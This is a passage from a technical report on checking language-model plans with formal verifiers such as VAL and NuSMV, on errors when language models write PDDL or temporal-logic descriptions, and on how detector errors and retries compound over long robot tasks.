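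The constant-time argument is also weaker for models that reason before they answer, because they can write more when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more for tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that step-by-step reasoning changes the original prompt. Their objection makes little difference to someone who needs a plan, though it may matter for a theory of what a language model is.

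The classical planners still did better in some domains. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. There may be exceptions, since *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed both LAMA and an optimal planner on one family of structured problems.

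Not all language models plan well. In *EvoPlan* (2026), language models that planned directly scored 0% on two renamed versions of Blocksworld. EvoPlan, which combines a language model with evolutionary search and formal planning, reached 74.0% and 78.7% with the open model Qwen3-32B. A robot that has to run a small model on its own hardware may still face the planning limits that Kambhampati and colleagues described.

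### Training against the verifier

A verifier can also help to train the planner. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL's verdicts as rewards for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model wrote several plans for each problem, and VAL's report determined the reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{valid plan that reaches the goal} \\ 0.1 & \text{valid steps, goal not reached} \\ 0 & \text{syntax error or other failure} \\ -0.1 & \text{unmet precondition} \end{cases}$$

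Oddly, an unreadable plan scores higher than a readable one with an impossible step. After training on example plans, 51.9% of the model's plans in ten familiar domains were valid. Training with VAL's rewards for half a pass through the data raised this to 80.1%. A model trained only on example plans, for three passes, reached 82.9%.

In two unfamiliar domains, every version of the model scored 0% on 500 problems. The plans mostly had correct syntax and broke few preconditions, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The model seems to have learned from VAL's rewards how to handle those ten domains, but not how to plan in general. The test covered only one small model and two unfamiliar domains, so it is weak evidence about how the same training would affect a much larger model.

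The reward also doesn't guarantee that the trained model's plans are valid. Even in the familiar domains, about one plan in five was still invalid, so a robot using this model would need to check its plans with VAL before acting. Each epoch also took roughly five times as long as in ordinary training because the model had to write several plans for each problem and VAL had to check them all.

### Why a good planner still needs a verifier

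Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and gave no valid plan for the other 115, almost a third. Corrêa and colleagues identified the failures by running VAL on every answer. Without VAL, a user might have a plan of several hundred steps and no easy way to know whether every step is possible. The classical planners in the comparison mostly avoid this problem because when they fail, they normally run out of time or memory and return nothing.

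The verifier's value depends only on how often the planner is wrong and how serious the consequences of a wrong plan would be, although Kambhampati and colleagues presented it as a remedy for language models' inability to plan. As models improve, the verifier has fewer errors to catch, but using it also takes fewer rounds and leaves fewer problems unanswered. If 97% of plans are valid, a verifier prevents three bad plans in a hundred. That probably matters little for arranging a lunch, but it could matter a lot for a robot that handles glass or medicine.

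### Model calls and unanswered problems

VAL takes very little compute to run. Its running time grows only moderately with plan length, and Belcamino and colleagues point out that checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. Most of the compute goes to calling the language model again. Each new prompt in the scheduling study contained the original request, the last answer and the errors reported in it.

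With GPT-4o, 137 Travel Planner requests ended without an accepted plan. If each used all ten rounds, those requests took 1,370 calls. With the calls for the other 43 requests included, that makes at least 33 calls per accepted plan. Direct prompting took 12 calls per correct plan but didn't show which plans were correct. Gundawar and colleagues stopped at ten rounds because of the cost. More rounds would presumably have solved more problems, though fewer than a calculation that treats attempts as independent would suggest.

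Reasoning models make each call more expensive. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, studied OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They found that its queries were slow and expensive, and that their cost was hard to predict. For the same money, other ways of using extra computation with an ordinary model could do just as well. Pairing o1 with outside checks improved its results further, but each extra round adds another unpredictable charge. A fair comparison would fix the budget in dollars, since ten rounds with a cheap model may cost less than one answer from a reasoning model.

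The loop doesn't specify what the robot should do when no plan passes the verifiers, so the designer has to decide whether the robot should ask a person, attempt a simpler task or stay where it is.

### Writing the critics

The benchmarks in the scheduling experiments came with working evaluation code, so the experiments leave out most of the work of building verifiers. For a new kitchen, somebody would have to write down every action, its preconditions and effects, and any other requirements.

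Language models can help write the critics. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for Travel Planner that check room types, cuisines, the budget and so on. The code needed only small corrections, mostly to syntax and function calls, before it worked as well as the existing critics. But they could confirm this only because they had the existing critics for comparison. Without them, an error in a new critic could go unnoticed, and formal models written by language models do contain errors.

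Some requirements may be impossible to write as a program. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) objects that tasks involving matters such as emotion or ethics may have no formal definition of a correct answer. A verifier can also check only what its language can express. Kambhampati and colleagues see less of a problem here, because different critics can use different languages and each needs to check only one aspect of a plan. In their view, a critic's approval is something like a certificate of "no objection". This standard is reasonable for a space mission, one of their examples, but it is weaker than a proof that the plan is correct. If nobody can write a critic for a requirement such as "don't upset the guests", the system must either leave it unchecked or use a soft critic, which offers no guarantee.

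### When a classical planner is enough

A classical planner can find a plan without a language model, using only the PDDL description that VAL needs to check one. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone requires more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

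Blocksworld is therefore useful for testing LLM-Modulo, though it gives little reason to use the method. LLM-Modulo makes more sense for problems like travel planning, where programs can check each requirement separately but no available planner can handle them all together. Kambhampati and colleagues also expect critics to be easier to combine than planners.

A language model can also give a classical planner a starting point. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans, right or wrong, to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft until it is valid. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps with GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from nothing. In Logistics, it needed 51.3 and 77.5. But the final plans were longer, and the drafts didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld. On problems this small, saving a few search steps hardly justifies a call to a large model.

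Adding a classical planner does not always save time either. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models described Sokoban puzzles in PDDL and passed them to a planner. This was considerably slower than having the models solve the puzzles themselves. The planner may be fast, but the language model still has to write the description and call the tools.

When a full PDDL description already exists, running both kinds of planner looks better than choosing one. Of the 360 tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, Scorpion Maidu solved 234 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, but they were good at different domains. Taking the better score in each domain gives 279, and running both planners on every task would solve at least that many. The classical planner could go first because it needs little compute, and the language model could take over if the classical planner ran out of time. VAL would then check the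 language model's plan before the robot moved.

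## Plan verification when a language model writes the formal model

Few robot owners could write the PDDL description that VAL needs for a new kitchen, so a language model may have to write it from ordinary text. VAL's checks are still sound relative to that description, but the description now comes from the same kind of system whose plans needed checking.

### From a written plan to a verdict

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o and GPT-5 to translate written plans into input for NuSMV, a model checker. A model checker takes a description of how a system moves from state to state, plus a rule, and searches for a sequence of states that breaks the rule. The rules are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, $G\,p$ means $p$ is true at every moment, and $F\,p$ means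 $p$ is true at some moment.

Suppose a cup is in a closed cupboard and the plan is "open the cupboard, pick up the cup, put it on the table". The translation has four parts:

1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false, such as "cupboard open", "holding cup" and "cup on table".
2. The starting description sets all three to false.
3. Each action becomes an update with a condition. "Holding cup" turns true at the pick-up stage only if "cupboard open" is already true.
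4. A variable called "stage" makes the actions happen in order.

The goal becomes the rule $F(\text{cup on table})$. NuSMV then follows the stages:

| After | Cupboard open | Holding cup | Cup on table |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | no | no | no |
| open the cupboard | yes | no | no |
| pick up the cup | yes | yes | no |
| put it on the table | yes | no | yes |

The cup reaches the table, so the plan is valid. Without the opening step, the condition for picking up the cup fails, so the cup never reaches the table and the plan is invalid.

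Even an accurate translation of this kind seems to be a looser check than VAL's. The rule $F(\text{cup on table})$ is satisfied if the cup is on the table at any moment, so a plan that puts it there and then takes it away would pass, though VAL would reject it. A plan with an impossible action, which VAL would also reject, could pass if the goal doesn't depend on that action, because an action whose condition fails leaves the variables unchanged.

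### Accuracy and unknown verdicts

Ramani and colleagues used a simplified version of the plan-verification task from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. Each item describes the environment, the goal and a plan in words, and the answer is "valid" or "invalid". The prompt included one worked example. If NuSMV couldn't read the translation, the verdict was "unknown". For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly, without NuSMV.

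| Method | Unknown | Accuracy without unknowns | Correct verdicts, all plans | Accepted plans that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34% | 59.19% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89% | 99.44% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 80% | 97.00% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.6% | 99.65% |

The accuracy figures exclude unknown verdicts, as do the F1 scores of 96.30 for GPT-5 and 51.48 for GPT-4o. The fourth column includes them, which gives $0.9313 \times 0.9589 = 0.893$ for GPT-5. Excluding them is defensible if the robot doesn't act on an unknown verdict, but it makes NuSMV look better than it should in a comparison with direct judgement, which always gave an answer.

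On this dataset, formal verification made the verdicts less accurate. GPT-5 alone was right more often and took about a third of the time. With GPT-4o, 41% of the plans that passed NuSMV were invalid, compared with 3% of those that GPT-4o accepted by itself. There is no evidence of a fault in NuSMV, which can only check the translation it receives. GPT-5's errors were mostly rejections of valid plans, which are safer than acceptances of invalid ones. Its precision and recall imply that, where there was a verdict, it rejected almost 7% of the valid plans and accepted under 1% of the invalid ones.

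Ramani and colleagues also found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent, but they don't say how many. The accuracy figure can't reveal these cases, because a wrong model often gives the right verdict. For instance, a model that leaves out the rule about cupboard doors still gives the right verdict on every plan that opens the door.

### A cupboard without a door

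Some errors in a formal description are visible because the checker can't parse the text or the planner finds no plan. Other errors cause no such failure, and everything runs even though the description is of the wrong problem.

Suppose a language model writes the PDDL for "pick up the cup" and forgets that the cupboard must be open. The proposed plan is "go to the cupboard, pick up the cup, go to the table, put down the cup". After the first step, the state is

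$$s = \{\text{robot at cupboard},\ \text{cup in cupboard},\ \text{gripper empty}\}.$$

The written preconditions are exactly these three facts, so $\text{pre}_{\text{written}} \subseteq s$ and VAL accepts the step. The real preconditions also include "cupboard open", which is not in $s$, so VAL would have rejected the plan if the description had been correct. Instead, VAL certifies the plan and the gripper hits the door.

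The harm this causes depends on what writes the plans. A language model may include "open the cupboard" anyway, because its training data contains a lot of text about cupboards. A classical planner uses only the written description, in which opening the door is an unnecessary step, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will always leave it out.

The example is realistic. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL for a household robot one action at a time. They warn that the model may overlook that furniture can be opened until it has written the action for opening it, so they run the whole process twice. GPT-4's draft of the action for picking up an object did require an open door, but the user had mentioned this in the prompt. The draft omitted the precondition that nothing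 is stacked on top of the object.

Too many preconditions are easier to notice than too few. GPT-4's action for slicing food required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time. No plan can satisfy both conditions, so the planner fails, which gives somebody a reason to look at the description.

### How often the errors are silent

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, measured both kinds of error. Their agent writes a complete PDDL description from a text that doesn't state the preconditions or effects. A classical planner finds a plan from this description, and a simulator with the correct rules then runs the plan. The table shows the outcomes for 106 problems:

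| Language model | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan found, but it failed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

The best model made almost no visible errors, so nine of its 11 failures were silent. One or two of these may have come from a separate step that converts plans into the simulator's format. Formalising still helped here, since DeepSeek solved only 79 problems when it wrote the plans directly.

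The agent can also ask another language model, which does not see the PDDL, to compare the plan with the original text. When Laule and colleagues removed this critic, silent failures rose from 9 to 28. The critic helped most on a puzzle about rings stacked on pegs, where the PDDL often lacked a precondition, as in the cupboard door example, and so allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another.

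Translation is more reliable when the action rules already exist and the language model only has to write the starting state and goal. In *Planetarium* (2024), 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL passed, and satisfied a language-model critic. All 59 of GPT-5.5's translations passed every check, but four were not equivalent to the reference problem. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 60 of its translations right.

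Problems with durations or quantities are harder to assess. GPT-5.5 passed all the checks on 98.3% of them but matched the reference on only 6.7%, and Opus 4.7 passed on 93.3% and matched on 25.0%. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because the comparison requires nearly the same encoding and different PDDL files can describe the same task. But some of the mismatches that Rosa and colleagues describe would matter for a robot, such as a missing starting quantity or a failure to specify what to minimise.

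In Rosa and colleagues' main experiments, the critic, GPT-4.1-mini, was a weak safeguard. They checked 24 translations by hand and found that the critic had accepted 9 of the 17 faithful ones and 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.55. On one group of 60 problems, the number of translations that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34 after rounds of feedback and repair, much as GPT-4 lost correct graph colourings when it critiqued its own answers.

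Large problems can also cause errors. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash translated problems with up to 100 blocks perfectly when the text listed every fact. But one sentence about 10,000 blocks can stand for tens of thousands of lines of PDDL, and models often failed when they had to write out everything such a short description implied. They did better when they wrote a short Python program to generate the PDDL.

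For rules in temporal logic, the best 2026 results are lower. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* that Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67%, with accuracy falling as the formulas became more complex. The formulas were randomly generated, and some were far more complex than any household rule. Some of the English was also faulty. Reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrased descriptions, which alone raised average success by about 10 points.

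### Testing a description with plans

A description can be too permissive, like the one without the cupboard door, or too strict, like the one for slicing food. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, tell these apart by exchanging plans between the written description and a correct one. Let $P$ be a set of plans made with the correct description and $P'$ a set made with the written one. The score is

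$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{plans in } P \text{ that the written description allows}}{|P|} + \frac{\text{plans in } P' \text{ that the correct description allows}}{|P'|}\right).$$

In the cupboard example, every correct plan also works under the written description, so the left-hand fraction is 1. If three out of four plans made with the written description skip the door, the right-hand fraction is 0.25 and the score is 0.625. A description that is too strict would show the reverse pattern.

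GPT-5-mini averaged 54% on this score across eight domains without feedback and up to 72% with it. Perfect scores remained uncommon, rising from 17 of 160 trials without feedback to at most 35 with it.

The score requires a correct description, which nobody has for a new kitchen. An owner could more easily supply a few plans that are known to work, and Oswald and colleagues also tried this as feedback. Known plans can reveal that a description is too strict, but they can't reveal the missing door, because a description that is too permissive still accepts all the good plans. Their other kind of feedback uses landmarks, which are actions that every correct plan must contain, or sets of actions from which every correct plan must contain at least one. "Open the cupboard" is a landmark for fetching the cup, so a plan without it would expose the error. When GPT-5-mini received one randomly chosen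 message at a time, landmarks raised its average score to 71% and known plans raised it to 64%. Oswald and colleagues computed the landmarks from the correct descriptions, but a person could state some of them in ordinary words.

### Human correction

The main remedy is for people to correct the description before the robot uses it. In the study by Guan and colleagues, graduate students who knew PDDL reviewed GPT-4's drafts of 41 actions in three domains. They found 3 syntax errors and 56 factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. This count excludes the easier syntax errors, which simple scripts had already caught. The household domain accounted for 53 of the 59 errors, or about 2.4 for each of its 22 actions.

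GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 messages in ordinary English. The three extra messages were needed because GPT-4 needed one correction twice and introduced two new errors. With the corrected descriptions, a classical planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all the package-delivery tasks, while GPT-4 alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the deliveries. The remaining failures came from translating the user's goal into PDDL. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six newer models on goals written by video-game testers, and the best translated 96% correctly.

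Each correction applies to all later plans, but 59 messages is a poor measure of the labour, most of which probably goes into finding the errors by comparing every precondition and effect with what the robot can do. Guan and colleagues don't expect users to find every error by reading, since people may not think of a constraint until they see a plan that violates it. If the planner finds no plan, they suggest asking the user for one and using VAL to find the first step that the description forbids. If a plan fails in the kitchen, the user can point to the action that went wrong, but the gripper may already have hit the door by then. Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that a person might certify a wrong description as correct.

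An owner who can't read PDDL or temporal logic needs a plain English version. Bayat and colleagues produce it with fixed grammatical rules, so the English follows the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) instead has the language model explain its own formula, but the explanation may describe the intended requirement rather than what the formula says. Even an exact translation won't make every error obvious. "To pick up the cup, the robot must be at the cupboard with an empty gripper" sounds reasonable, and the owner has to notice that it doesn't mention the door.

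## How detector errors and retries add up over a long task

If a robot gets one retry per step and nothing checks the second attempt, as in the earlier calculation for Guardian, only the detector's balanced accuracy matters. If the robot can instead keep retrying a step until the detector accepts it, false accepts and false rejects have very different effects, and the difference becomes large over a long task.

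### Retrying until the detector accepts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, $\alpha$ the detector's false-accept rate and $\beta$ its false-reject rate. The detector accepts any given attempt with probability

$$a = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

After a rejection the robot tries again at the same odds. Rejections therefore make the loop longer but don't change the mix of results that the detector finally accepts. As with GPT-4's self-critique, the chance that an accepted step truly succeeded is

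$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{a},$$

and the robot needs $1/a$ attempts on average. Written as odds, the same result is

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability $p = 0.7$. Without a detector, all ten succeed $0.7^{10} = 2.8\%$ of the time. The table compares three hypothetical detectors, each with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average score of the best detector in FailBench.

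| Detector | α | β | Accepted step truly succeeded | All ten steps succeeded | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.06 | 85% | 19% | 12.9 |
| Even | 0.23 | 0.23 | 89% | 30% | 16.4 |
| Strict | 0.06 | 0.40 | 96% | 66% | 22.8 |

With one unchecked retry per step, all three would have given 13%.

The asymmetry follows from the odds formula. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the odds that an accepted step succeeded, whereas halving $\beta$ from 0.23 raises them by only 15%. For the even detector, halving $\alpha$ would raise ten-step success from 30% to 54%, while halving $\beta$ would raise it to only 35%. A false reject leads to another attempt, but a false accept sends the robot on to the next step with the current one undone. To complete all ten steps 90% of the time with $\beta = 0.23$, the detector would need a false-accept rate of about 2%. Better skills also help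 a lot, since with $p = 0.95$ the even detector would give 86% ten-step success.

This formula can make a very strict detector look better than it is. In the FailBench sample where RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of 30 successes, the measured false-accept rate $\alpha$ was 0. If that were the true rate, every accepted step would be correct, and the ten steps would take 214 attempts. But 30 failures are too few to distinguish a rate of 0 from one of 5%, and at 5% the robot would complete all ten steps only 6% of the time.

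### Spills, repeats and limited attempts

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, that a failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged, that the robot can safely redo a completed step, and that it has unlimited attempts. All of these assumptions can fail in a kitchen. If the robot misses the cup while pouring, juice spills on the counter and the next attempt starts with less. A needless retry can also undo a finished step.

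Let $g$ be the chance that a failed attempt makes the step impossible, and $h$ the chance that the robot ruins a completed step after a false reject. An accepted success now has to happen before either kind of damage, which gives

$$P(\text{step succeeds}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{a + (1-p)(1-\alpha)g + p\beta h}.$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The damage rates are again only illustrations.

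| Detector | Original assumptions | At most three attempts per step | One failure in ten is a spill | One false reject in five ruins the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19% | 17% | 15% | 17% |
| Even | 30% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Strict | 66% | 9% | 35% | 20% |

The strict detector loses most of its advantage if repetition is risky, and it comes last if the robot has only three attempts. With that limit, the robot using the strict detector gives up on 86% of tasks, but it has detected the failure and can at least ask for help. It wrongly reports completion on only 5%. With the lenient detector, the robot gives up on 10% of tasks and wrongly reports completion on 73%.

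How strict a detector should be depends on how many attempts are available. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found this pattern in software agents fixing bugs. With one attempt, filtering the agent's fixes through a language-model verifier lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. A planner that chose the threshold from labelled examples used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

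In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of detector errors directly by adding errors to a success detector that decided when a simulated two-armed robot should return control to its planner. An error rate of 10% did no harm. Above that, false accepts reduced success drastically and false rejects reduced it moderately. The formula predicts some harm even at 10%, but this planner looks at the scene again after every step, so it can repeat an instruction if the detector ended the step too early. The added errors were independent of each other, but Hu and colleagues warn that real errors may persist.

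Success on long tasks can fall faster than multiplying per-step success rates would predict. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026), a simulated robot whose planner paused it to think completed 83.8% of tasks with one or two subgoals but 6.8% of those with eight to ten. If these groups average 1.5 and 9 subgoals, independent steps would predict about 35% for the longer tasks. The longer tasks may also have harder individual steps, so compounding errors can't explain the whole drop. The paper also examines 231 failures from an earlier run of this system and finds several causes that the multiplication leaves out. The robot sometimes handled objects whose subgoals it had already met, repeated attempts used up the planning budget, and false declarations of success ended tasks that the robot might still have completed.

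### Errors that repeat

If the robot's arm blocks the camera's view at every grasp, the detector rejects every success and the robot never gets past that step. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a similar problem with a standard scoring program for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The program looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, so a model that always words its answers differently could be right every time and still never pass.

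False accepts can persist too. If the even detector's errors were independent, taking the majority of three verdicts on each attempt would raise its ten-step success from 30% to 53%. But detectors often make the same mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues found 59 attempts in FailBench that all 11 detectors misjudged, even after excluding two others that nearly always answer "failure".

Voting helps in the long run only if it lowers $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, the ratio from the odds formula. Iyengar measured the effect of repeated verdicts on answers to written questions, using eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the ratio rose slightly. On GPQA,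 a set of hard science questions, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved final success by 1.2 to 4.8 points. Developers have to test whether extra verdicts help on a particular task, because they can't tell from the judges' average accuracy.

A later check may also miss the error. According to *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), failures that a robot has already marked as successes are harder to find than ordinary execution failures. This is probably because the robot has already caught most of the obvious ones.

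### Ten tries with a sound verifier

A sound verifier has $\alpha = 0$ under its own model, so the only uncertainty is whether any try passes. In the Travel Planner experiment, GPT-4o succeeded on 8.33% of requests at the first attempt. The formula for independent guesses, $1-(1-q)^N$, gives a success rate of about 58% for ten tries at that rate. Ten rounds of LLM-Modulo solved only 23.89%, even though the later rounds had the critics' feedback, which should have made them better than fresh guesses.

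One reason retries can help less than the average success rate suggests is that some problems are harder than others, as with GPT-4's graph colourings. In the extreme case, a model might always solve 15 of the 180 requests and never solve the others, so ten tries would solve no more requests than one. Iyengar gives a less extreme example, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Calculating from its measured success rate on each problem gives only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

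The published results allow a rough test of this explanation for Travel Planner. Gundawar and colleagues report that GPT-4o's correct plans rose from 1 to 8 on the 60 requests with the most constraints, which leaves a rise from 14 to 35 on the other 120. Applying the formula to each group separately predicts 53% success overall, only five or six points below the original prediction of 58%. The formula predicts about nine successes on the hardest requests, close to the actual eight, but 85 on the easier ones, where GPT-4o had 35. Difficulty surely varies within each group as well, but it would have to vary a great deal to explain all of the gap on the easier requests.

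Repeated errors are the other likely reason. Gundawar and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next word. Its answers could change only because the feedback changed the prompt, so it could repeat much the same mistake. GPT-4o did better when ruled-out rooms were deleted from the prompt, which supports this explanation, since the deletions would hardly have helped if the model had stopped choosing those rooms on its own.

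### The ceiling on resampling

Most verifiers are not sound. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; earlier titled "Inference Scaling fLaws") examined what happens when a model keeps generating answers until an imperfect verifier accepts one. The paper used the ordinary tests in two sets of programming problems as verifiers, and much more thorough tests to determine which accepted programs were correct.

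More tries can't raise accuracy above the share of accepted answers that are correct. With $N$ tries on problems of equal difficulty, the chance of returning a correct answer is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^N\right].$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1, but the fraction in front does not change. For several weaker models, that fraction was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of tries would let them match it. Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejects less of a problem because the model can keep generating answers until a correct one passes. That is reasonable for programs but less so for a robot's physical attempts.

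*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the same limit as a gap between coverage (at least one answer is correct) and selection (the system returns a correct answer). In Iyengar's data, the Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems after enough tries, but the share it answered correctly by majority vote stayed at about 43%.

Each extra try still adds a small chance of success despite the ceiling, so the reason to stop is the harm a wrong answer can do. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. They did not count computation against the score. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

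Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These assumptions give the following shares of all tasks:

| Try | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
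| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

By the third try, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right, because most of the easy tasks are finished and 97% of those left are hard. This happens even though the tests are no less accurate than before. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two tries.

The false-accept rate also depends on what the verifier is checking. Iyengar found that the same programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives from weaker models because they measured something different, the share of accepted programs that were wrong. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes so few of them that most of its accepted programs are correct. A developer who upgrades a robot's planner or skills should therefore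 measure $\alpha$ again.

A robot can also learn about its situation from repeated rejections. The apple may have slipped on the first failed grasp, but after three failures it is more likely to be wedged behind a jar. In that case, the chance of success was never 0.7, and an acceptance on the fourth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one on the first. Moving the jar would probably help more than trying another grasp.
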